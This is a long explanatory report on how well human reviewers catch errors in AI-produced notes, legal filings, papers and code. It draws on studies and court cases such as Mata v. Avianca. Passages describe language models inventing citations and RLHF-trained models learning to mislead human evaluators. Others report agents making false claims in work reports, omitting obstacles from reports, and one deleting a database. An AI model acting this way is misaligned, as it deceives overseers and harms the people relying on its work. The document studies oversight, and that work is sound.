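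An audit of three commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues found errors in 31.3% of drafts. If clinicians caught and fully corrected a third of the faulty drafts, about 21% of the signed notes would still contain an error. If they corrected half, about 16% would. Doctors who remember the conversation well might catch more than half.

Records of how much doctors edit give only a rough idea of how closely they check. The physicians in the pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of the notes that had editing records unchanged. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. The physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so much of this editing was probably stylistic, and a draft left unchanged may not have needed edits.

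Doctors' own accounts suggest that editing AI-generated notes is common but varies from doctor to doctor. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% corrected nearly all of the documents, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, with no effect on patient care.

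Notes that doctors write themselves also contain errors. Fox and colleagues used AI models to check 98 clinician-written notes, from two public collections of recorded or simulated consultations, against the transcripts. Under a strict standard, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection, where missing facts were the most common problem, and 7.1 in the other. Doctors may have left out some details for good reason. In an American survey cited by Ben Abacha and colleagues, one in five patients who read their notes reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. An AI draft that still contains an error after review could therefore be as good as the note a doctor would have written.

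### Editing machine translation

Translators were correcting machine output, a job called post-editing, long before doctors were. Post-editing is a useful comparison because the editor has the complete source text at hand.

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared specialised texts translated by DeepL, Systran and eTranslation with versions edited by translators and by experts in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The researchers classified the errors in each version, including omissions, wrong technical terms and overly literal passages, and ranked the most frequent types.

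Awkward style was the second most frequent type of error in the versions that language-processing experts had edited, but only the seventh in those that translators had edited. Translators may be better at noticing clumsy prose, as one would expect, but the rankings don't show what share of the errors each group caught. Awkward style could also have ranked second because the experts removed more of the other types of error. The comparison does suggest that the errors left after review depend partly on the reviewer's training, so a text that satisfies one kind of expert may still contain errors that another would have caught.

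### What seems to move the catch rate

The medical studies that allow an estimate put the human catch rate for text anywhere from about a quarter to more than nine-tenths.

| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians answering patients (Biro) | Four errors in AI-drafted replies | 25% to 35% for each error |
| Clinicians checking AI summaries against the source (Bedi) | Omissions | 50% on average; 20%, 63% and 70% individually |
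| The same clinicians | Unsupported sentences | 47% |
| Physicians signing dictated notes (Zhou) | Significant errors that transcriptionists had left | 49% |
| Radiologists proofreading reports (Shen) | Planted errors of several kinds | 52% to 94% |
| Professional transcriptionists (Zhou) | Significant errors in software transcripts | 91% |

Reviewers caught the highest share of errors when finding them was their main task. Transcriptionists edit professionally, and Shen's radiologists only had to proofread, while Biro's physicians were using the drafts to answer patients faster. But the studies at the top and bottom of the table differ in many other ways, including the kind of error and what the reviewer could check it against. No study here gave the same faulty drafts to similar reviewers with and without the source, which would be the simplest way to measure how much the source helps.

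Time probably matters as well. Bedi's clinicians spent more than 11 minutes on each summary, whereas clinicians in a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. But some errors can be caught quickly. Shen reports that human readers took an average of 109 seconds, and some of the radiologists caught nearly everything, because a short report that contradicts itself doesn't take long to check.

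Experience helped the radiologists, and the residents did much worse than their senior colleagues. But in the 2013 study of security review described earlier, more experienced developers found no more flaws than others. This may be because senior radiologists have spent years reading this kind of report, while developers can spend years writing software without much practice at looking for security holes.

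Omissions are not clearly harder for people to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues point out that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as plain factual mistakes, and Bedi's clinicians did about equally well on omissions and unsupported sentences. O'Kane and colleagues take the more intuitive view that omissions are especially difficult to spot, and both may be right. Bedi asked the clinicians to search the source for missing material, so they could find it on the page, and Biro's two omissions were dangerous symptoms that doctors learn to recognise. A missing detail that is neither alarming nor written down in front of the reviewer could be much harder to notice.

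Catch rates vary as much between individuals as between some of the tasks. Bedi's three clinicians had the same instructions and the same kind of documents, yet one left 30% of the omissions unmarked and another left 80%. A hospital that relied on an average catch rate of 50% would protect some patients far less than others, depending on who signed the note.

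## What do errors that got past reviewers in courts, journals and software show?

Experiments can show how many planted errors people catch, but they rarely show how one error gets past several people in a row. Court records sometimes do, because a judge who discovers an invented case can question the lawyers under oath about what they read and looked up.

### Mata v. Avianca, person by person

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. Judge P. Kevin Castel's 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how Mata's lawyers came to cite cases that did not exist in their response.

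Steven Schwartz wrote the answer. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He asked it for cases that supported his argument, and it invented them. He never had the full text of any of them. He searched for one, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it, although it is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before first citing it. He thought it might be unpublished or hard to get, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

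Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. He had read the document for style and grammar but hadn't looked at any of the cases, and there is no sign that he asked Schwartz about the research.

Avianca's lawyers did look the cases up. On 15 March they told the court that they couldn't find most of them, and they listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz withdrew nothing. The court then ran its own search, failed to find several of the cases and ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

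This gave both lawyers another chance. On 25 April LoDuca submitted an affidavit with excerpts of the supposed decisions, which Schwartz had collected. The *Varghese* excerpt begins as a suit over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had refused to let him board. Another decision cites itself as precedent. LoDuca had looked over the affidavit before signing it, but later testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. Schwartz admitted the truth a month after the filing, when Judge Castel had threatened sanctions. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

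The firm's own review missed the invented cases, but Avianca's lawyers caught them within two weeks, and the cases never influenced a ruling. Avianca's lawyers had a reason to look for faults and no reason to trust Schwartz. LoDuca reviewed the document for clumsy prose, but ChatGPT's mistakes are usually not in the writing style.

### When the court adopts the error

American trial judges often ask one side's lawyer to draft the court's written order. If the judge signs the draft without looking up the cases it cites, any invented case in it becomes part of the ruling.

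In an early example from Georgia, a court refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce in an order that relied on two non-existent cases (*Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins, 2025). Her ex-husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order and had cited the same two cases earlier. When the woman pointed out the problem on appeal, the lawyer ignored it and filed a reply with 15 citations, 11 of which were invented or irrelevant. The Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected AI but made no finding about how the cases got into the order.

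In a later Georgia case, Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial. According to the state Supreme Court's opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, admitted that she used AI software to draft her briefs and a proposed order refusing the request, and that she did not independently verify the citations. The trial court issued an order that she had largely prepared. Nine of the order's citations were to cases that didn't exist or didn't support the point.

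Leslie's brief to the Supreme Court also misdescribed cases. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* (2026) reported that Chief Justice Nels Peterson questioned her about the non-existent cases at a hearing about six months after the trial court's order. She said she didn't believe the citations had been in her version. A week after the court demanded an explanation, she acknowledged using AI and identified 12 more bad citations in her earlier briefs.

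The trial judge or Leslie's superiors could have caught the errors by looking up the cases. The elected District Attorney's name was on the briefs. Two justices objected to the court's criticism of her office, arguing that she had to be able to rely on her staff. LoDuca had relied on Schwartz for much the same reason. The Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and told the trial court to write a new order without help from either side.

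A California dispute over a dog named Kyra shows how an error can pass from one side's documents into the other's. The full opinion appears in the State Bar of California's seminar materials, *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted to share custody of the dog with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Everyone listed in the table handled two supposed precedents, *Twigg* and *Teegarden*.

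| Person | What they had to go on | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Munoz | A Reddit article by a blogger that described *Twigg* | Cited *Twigg* in her sworn declaration |
| Roxanne Bonar, her lawyer and cousin | The same article | Cited both cases in a letter without verifying them |
| Torres's lawyer | Bonar's letter and the declaration | Did not challenge *Twigg*, then put both cases in the draft order |
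| The court commissioner | The draft order | Approved it |
| Bonar, on appeal | The signed order | Cited both cases again |

Torres's side did not report that the cases were invented until after August 2025, nearly a year after the hearing. Bonar insisted that they were real and supplied more publication details for *Twigg*, which were also false. She later said she had assumed "the citations had already been vetted" because they were in the court's records. The appeal court concluded that AI had apparently generated *Teegarden*. Bonar conceded that AI tools might have given her false information about both cases, but nobody established who or what first invented *Twigg*.

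Mixon's *Citation Laundering* describes how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. In this case, each extra person made the citations look safer without making them more reliable. Opposing lawyers don't always catch fake cases either. Avianca's lawyers exposed them in two weeks, but Torres's lawyer copied fake cases into an order against her own client. The appeal court held that relying on invented cases was an error but left the order in place, because Torres's own side had drafted it and had not objected in time.

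### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, lists court decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. The legal AI vendor Vaquill reports that it had 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 (68%) came from the United States. Williams cites more than 2,293, which is probably a more recent count. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

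Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. He makes some exceptions when AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry can cover many errors. The *Mata* entry lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented cases and a false quotation.

The database grew by about five entries a day between May and October, which could happen without lawyers becoming more careless. Judges have learned to look for AI mistakes, Charlotin adds older decisions as he learns of them, and more people now use AI to write court documents. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

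The total is a poor measure of how often qualified reviewers fail. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions involve people who represented themselves. They may have had nobody to check their work before filing, and many had no access to a lawyer. An entry can also record a successful check, as in *Mata*, where the other side found the problem before the judge ruled.

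### Invented references in accepted papers

Co-authors are expected to read a scientific paper before submitting it, reviewers then assess it, and a senior reviewer or editor usually makes a recommendation. Naito cites an estimate that at least two references that AI had probably invented appeared in about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two leading conferences, NeurIPS (AI) and USENIX Security (computer security).

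A reference that leads nowhere may be a garbled version of a real one rather than an invented one, and people made such mistakes before AI. Counting only papers with two or more suspicious references reduces the chance that a single mistake puts a paper on the list, but it leaves out papers with one invented reference.

Peer reviewers mainly judge whether the research is new, sound and clearly explained, and they don't normally look up every item in a long bibliography. An invented reference in an accepted paper shows that nobody effectively checked that reference, including the authors who cited it, but it doesn't show that the reviewers misjudged the science.

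Some papers may also have had fewer human readers than the review process implies. Naito cites a separate estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, were entirely AI-generated.

Unlike the court database, the conference figure is a share of all accepted papers, so it gives a rough residual error rate of 5% for invented references. Calculating a catch rate would also require the number of submissions that arrived with them. If 5% of submissions had invented references, peer review made no difference, but if 20% did, most of those papers weren't accepted, although reviewers may have rejected them for other reasons.

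### Why software failures are harder to reconstruct

A court opinion usually identifies who drafted a document and who signed it. Software has no equivalent public record. When a faulty change takes a service offline, the company decides whether to publish an account and how much to say about the review. Many companies leave out names so that staff will report mistakes freely.

An incident counts as a failure of human review only if the account establishes that AI wrote the change, that a person examined it before release and didn't just approve it, and that the change caused the harm. If an agent deletes a database by running a command, there may have been no proposed change for anyone to review. Such an incident is a reason to restrict what agents can do, but it provides little evidence of how well people catch errors.

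In software, unlike in courts and journals, successful checks often leave a record. When a reviewer finds a bug and sends a pull request back, the comment usually stays in the project's history. A company can also trace later bugs to the changes that introduced them. Suppose its reviewers caught 40 bugs in AI-written changes last year, and engineers have since traced another 20 to changes that passed review. The reviewers caught at most two-thirds of the bugs, because some may still be undiscovered, as in Fagan's inspections at IBM.

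### The missing denominator

In law, almost nothing records the errors that reviewers catch. A lawyer who looks up an invented case and deletes it from the draft leaves no trace in the court's files. *Mata* is a rare exception. The lawyers who defended Schwartz's firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases in their own brief's table of authorities. The public knows that they noticed and corrected the error only because they had already submitted the brief.

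The number of known cases depends on how many drafts contained an invented citation (F), the share of these that reviewers caught before filing (h), and the share of the escaped ones that someone later exposed and recorded (s):

known cases = F × (1 − h) × s.

Only the left-hand side is known. If each of the 2,184 decisions came from one faulty draft, the following combinations would all give that total.

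| Caught before filing | Faulty drafts, if every escape is exposed | Faulty drafts, if one escape in ten is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,368 | 43,680 |
| 90% | 21,840 | 218,400 |
| 99% | 218,400 | 2,184,000 |

The database is therefore consistent with lawyers catching half of all invented citations or 99% of them. If researchers checked every citation in a random sample of a thousand court filings, they would learn how many filings still contained invented ones, including those that no opponent or judge had noticed. To calculate the catch rate, they would also need the AI's original drafts.

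Whether an error is discovered also depends on what kind it is. A reader can find out that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support an argument, and lawyers may disagree about what it means. Invented cases are therefore probably over-represented among known AI errors in law. Williams cites research suggesting that other errors are common. In one study, commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. A New York judge has also called the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

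An invented citation can draw attention to other errors, as another Georgia case suggests. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes an appeal ruling on an order that a plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted and a trial court had adopted without noticing its errors. The order relied on at least one hallucinated case, misquoted real cases, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination and ignored binding Georgia precedent.

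Invented citations are also among the easiest errors to catch beforehand, so these cases are better evidence of whether people check than of how well they check. LoDuca read for style, Leslie didn't verify her citations, and Bonar assumed that the court had verified them. They could have exposed the fake cases with a few minutes of searching. Schwartz is the exception, because he looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and explained the failure away. The court record is a much weaker guide to errors that survive a careful reading, such as a plausible but wrong account of what a real case decided. The experiments with planted errors are more useful for those.

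## Why do reviewers miss errors?

Peter LoDuca missed the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* because he never looked them up. The physicians in Joshua Biro's study read the AI drafts, but most of them still missed most of the errors. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, notes that human review depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, an assumption that "does not always hold true."

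### Trust in the machine

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output, which the EU AI Act warns about. Psychologists first described it in aviation, long before language models existed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and explained the problem in terms of attention. People with several tasks stop watching the automated one, because it usually goes well, and attend to those they do by hand. When a machine recommends something, they may accept it without looking for evidence as they otherwise would. They then follow wrong advice and miss problems the machine didn't flag.

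Some participants in these experiments had looked at the reading that contradicted the machine but did not take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it.

A study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate. The radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

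| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Errors in a language model's advice can mislead even doctors who have been trained to evaluate it critically. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted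 errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for those who received only sound recommendations.

The 76.1% average appears to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the doctors did as well on those three as the comparison group, they got about 62% right on the three with bad advice. That would mean that, more often than not, they either resisted the bad advice or never read it.

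Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap arises because only one group got helpful advice. A cleaner method is to have people decide alone, show them the machine's answer, and count how often they change a correct judgment to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, credits a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues with proposing this method. Another is to compare people's accuracy with and without AI, as in a simulated study of 223 health care professionals described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

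Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers feared that doctors would adopt its assessments without thinking, so they tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in how the doctors recorded the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Wholesale copying would probably have shown up. But a doctor who agreed with a correct assessment would have written much the same note without it, so the comparison doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong one.

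The strength of the bias seems to depend on the work. Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to doing several tasks at once, but *Stuck on Suggestions* cites later research that found automation bias in people with only one task, possibly because the machine's output was hard to verify. Under time pressure, people relied on automation more in some studies and less in others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, interface design and whether people are accountable for the result also seem to matter.

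An AI draft can also change what the reviewer thinks is right. The same report describes a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested. After such a shift, a reviewer judges the draft by views that the draft itself influenced.

### Errors that rarely turn up

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear, whether or not a machine is involved. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping, partly transparent objects, like those in an X-ray of a suitcase. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

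People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before they report one. These problems need different remedies. Searching for longer helps those who stop too early, but people who require stronger evidence may have already seen the target and dismissed it.

The effect also occurs in clinical practice. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half of the scans showed cancer, they missed 12%.

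Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff questioned how much of the laboratory effect came from failing to see the target. Volunteers who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times may press that key out of habit and realise their mistake a moment later. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then allowed corrections with more cluttered pictures that resembled real luggage, and people still missed many of the rare targets. So habit explains some misses in simple searches, but not those in harder ones.

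All of these experiments used images. Reviewers usually have to read a medical note or a contract from start to finish, so stopping early may matter less than with images. When errors are rare, though, readers could still be quicker to explain away an odd phrase. If so, experiments in which half of the documents contain an error will overstate how well people catch errors at work. In the mammogram study, the catch rate fell from 88% in the test session to 70% in the clinic.

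### Fluent prose

Unlike the dictation software described earlier, language models rarely produce garbled sentences, which make readers look again. Readers may even treat good writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to questions, with explanations of varying length, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging whether an answer was correct when the wording of the explanation reflected how certain the model was.

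That experiment varied only length and expressions of confidence, but other features also make prose persuasive. There is even less direct evidence in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language strengthens automation bias, but none of the studies it found had tested this.

According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase reviewers' over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that points to the relevant line of a contract makes the answer quicker to check, while one that gives three plausible reasons for a diagnosis adds three more things to check.

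*Trusting the Tool* also mentions recent research on office work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A reviewer who feels they understand the material well has no obvious reason to reread the draft.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model until its answers score well. If the raters overlook certain errors, training may favour answers that contain them.

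In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to catch. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge output from before and after training, without telling them which was which. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Each of 35 readers had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right, and could consult the story. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

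Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their output. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that people recognised as wrong, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward designed for this task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Story questions, reward based on general user preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
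| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

A reader choosing between the two answers at random would have caught half of the wrong ones. After training, the readers caught fewer than half, so the models' arguments were leading them away from the right answer.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but the programs had changed in ways that made their usual checks less effective. Wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test a student wrote, while some of the later ones passed all three to five. The later programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small, separately named functions, so the students relied more heavily on their tests. On the story questions, the untrained model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The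 trained model's arguments were consistent, and in one case a reader was convinced by invented economic statistics supporting a wrong answer.

It is less clear whether normal training caused the change. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process had cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The scoring model wasn't given the story at all. Training could therefore reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct.

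Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two story settings, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern didn't return. That pattern therefore seems to depend on both the particular model and the missing text.

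The lead author of the original paper replied that the limited information was deliberate, because the human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. Their objection seems right, since a developer who wanted accurate answers would let the model read the text.

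The programming result also has weaknesses. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for the simple tests people tend to write. The training process also cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that the students struggled with. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment.

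Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and nothing they found undermines what it measured. In that study, people with the same time and tools caught far fewer errors in one set of wrong answers than in another. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. It remains uncertain how often training commercial models has this effect.

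### Nothing on the page to check

Williams doubts that a lawyer can find a missing precedent without redoing the research, because careful reading helps only with what is on the page.

Williams says a lawyer facing this problem can turn down the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts where its reliability is known, redo everything, or check what can be checked and accept the risk on the rest. Redoing everything leads to what legal scholars call the verification-value paradox, in which checking uses up most of the time saved.

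An experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) shows how easily people overlook what a document leaves out. Participants saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with a final branch for "all other problems", and estimated how often each was the cause. Those who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to the final branch. Others saw a version without several major causes, including faults in the ignition and starting systems. They should have attributed about 47% of failures to the final branch, since it now covered the missing causes, but they attributed only 14%.

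The participants knew that cars have ignition systems, but the diagram looked complete, so they didn't ask what else belonged in it. A well-organised AI summary could have the same effect, particularly if it has a heading for everything the reader expects.

In the medical studies described earlier, clinicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, which seems to contradict Williams. But Biro's physicians missed most errors of both kinds, and the study included only four errors, so even a fairly large difference between the two could have gone unnoticed.

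The studies show that reviewers don't always have to redo the work to check it. The physicians in Biro's study could draw on their training, and the clinicians in Bedi's could compare the summary with the full record, which is quicker than examining the patient again.

How hard an omission is to find depends on what cues the reader has that something is missing. Anyone can see an empty allergy field on a form, and someone who knows the symptoms of a blood clot can notice that a warning about one is missing. If a patient mentioned a new medicine in passing and the note leaves it out, the doctor has to remember the remark or go back to the transcript. When a precedent is missing, a lawyer who doesn't already know the case has no such cue.

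### Reading the report instead of the work

An agent's summary also affects what the reviewer checks. If the summary lists three changed files, the reviewer opens those three. If it says that all the tests passed, the reviewer sees little reason to run them again. An inaccurate summary can therefore hide an error that the reviewer would have noticed in the work itself.

In the security-patch experiment by Iannone and colleagues, all participants were told that the AI-written fixes they were comparing had already passed the relevant tests. When explaining their choices, the students mentioned security in 49% of their answers, while the professionals mentioned it in only 27% and wrote more about good coding practice. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have assumed the fixes were correct because of the earlier tests. That assumption was reasonable because the fixes had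 passed, but it would have been a mistake if they had not.

How often such statements are false depends on what they describe. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37% of agents' work reports, while Gong and colleagues found serious mismatches in 1.7% of pull requests. The studies used different methods, but they also checked different things. Gong's team compared descriptions with the code, which any reviewer can do. Yang's team compared reports with the agents' logs, which also show whether an agent ran a test or where it uploaded a file. Reviewers can't see either in the code alone, so someone who reads every line of a change could still believe a false report of how the agent tested it.

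Misreports don't necessarily become rarer as models improve in other ways. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose an agent is asked to summarise five contracts but can't open one. If it summarises the other four without saying so, every sentence in its report may be true, and the reader has to count the contracts to notice the gap.

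Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the problem is at least partly fixable. OpenAI measured what the models reported, and Gong's and Yang's teams examined what agents wrote. None of them planted false reports and counted how many reviewers noticed, so we can't tell from their work how often reviewers catch misreports.

### Does an AI label make people more careful?

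If reviewers trust AI output too much, telling them which parts AI wrote might help. Two of the experiments described earlier tested how people respond to being told this, but neither measured whether they caught more errors.

In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, people wrote all the code, but some passages carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so any difference in how they read it came from the label, not the code.

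The label made people spend about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and 15 extra seconds (60% more) on a more complicated 25-line passage. It made no difference on very short passages. Eye movements suggest that people did not read the labelled code more closely, although many said they had reviewed it more thoroughly. People's eyes move in short jumps when they read closely and longer jumps when they skim, and the jumps were about the same length with and without the label.

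The extra time might still have helped. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. But noticing a bug may also have made them look longer.

Twelve of the 32 also applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and paid attention to style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager, who trusted AI's logic more than people's, reported paying little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare. A label could make such a reviewer more likely to miss a logic error.

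Seven participants treated the prompt in the label as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code to check whether the tool had followed it. The prompt gave them a standard outside the code, which a label saying only "AI" would not have done.

Iannone and colleagues studied whether people changed their preference between two security fixes after hearing who had written them. AI had written both fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one and an AI model the other, and let them change their mind. The 93 participants whose answers the researchers analysed switched in 17% of cases when they heard that AI had written their choice, and in 6% when they heard that a person had.

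Nearly all of the difference came from the students. The 14 professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each condition, which is too few cases to rule out a modest effect. In more than 70% of the explanations for their final choice, participants didn't comment on who had written the fix. Since both fixes worked, a switch was neither a caught error nor a false alarm. The students' distrust shows that automation bias isn't universal, but rejecting a good fix because of its author is no better than accepting a bad one.

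### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer needs to know what good work looks like, and people mostly learn that by doing the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes this practice away. After years of watching a machine run a chemical plant, an operator may be out of practice at running it by hand. She suspected that the automated systems of the time relied on skills operators had built up before automation, which the next generation wouldn't have. The most reliable systems might therefore require the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

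A study of colonoscopy suggests that this can happen within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in workload or in the kind of patient could account for part of the drop. It also tested doctors without AI, whereas a reviewer normally sees the AI's output.

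In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised experiment on how using AI affects people's learning of new skills. The 52 developers, most early in their careers, completed programming tasks with a code library they had never used, then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used an AI assistant for the tasks averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most.

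The quiz came right after a short session, so it can't show what happens over a career. Developers who learn less about one library may also have more time to learn something else. In medicine, the concern still rests largely on opinion. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review of how trainees use these tools, warns that convenient, fluent answers may lead less experienced learners to accept a diagnosis too early, but it bases this warning on viewpoint articles and surveys.

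Shen and Tamkin also found that the loss depended on how people used the assistant. Developers who left the coding to it did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it how the library worked, or about the code it had written, scored much better.

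## What happens when AI produces more than people can review?

Even a skilled reviewer can run out of time. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani calls it a "happy accident" that code review ever kept up. A senior engineer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it. People still read at the same speed, but an agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph.

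### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to merge twice as many pull requests. Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 for *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Output hardly changed when the target was set. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

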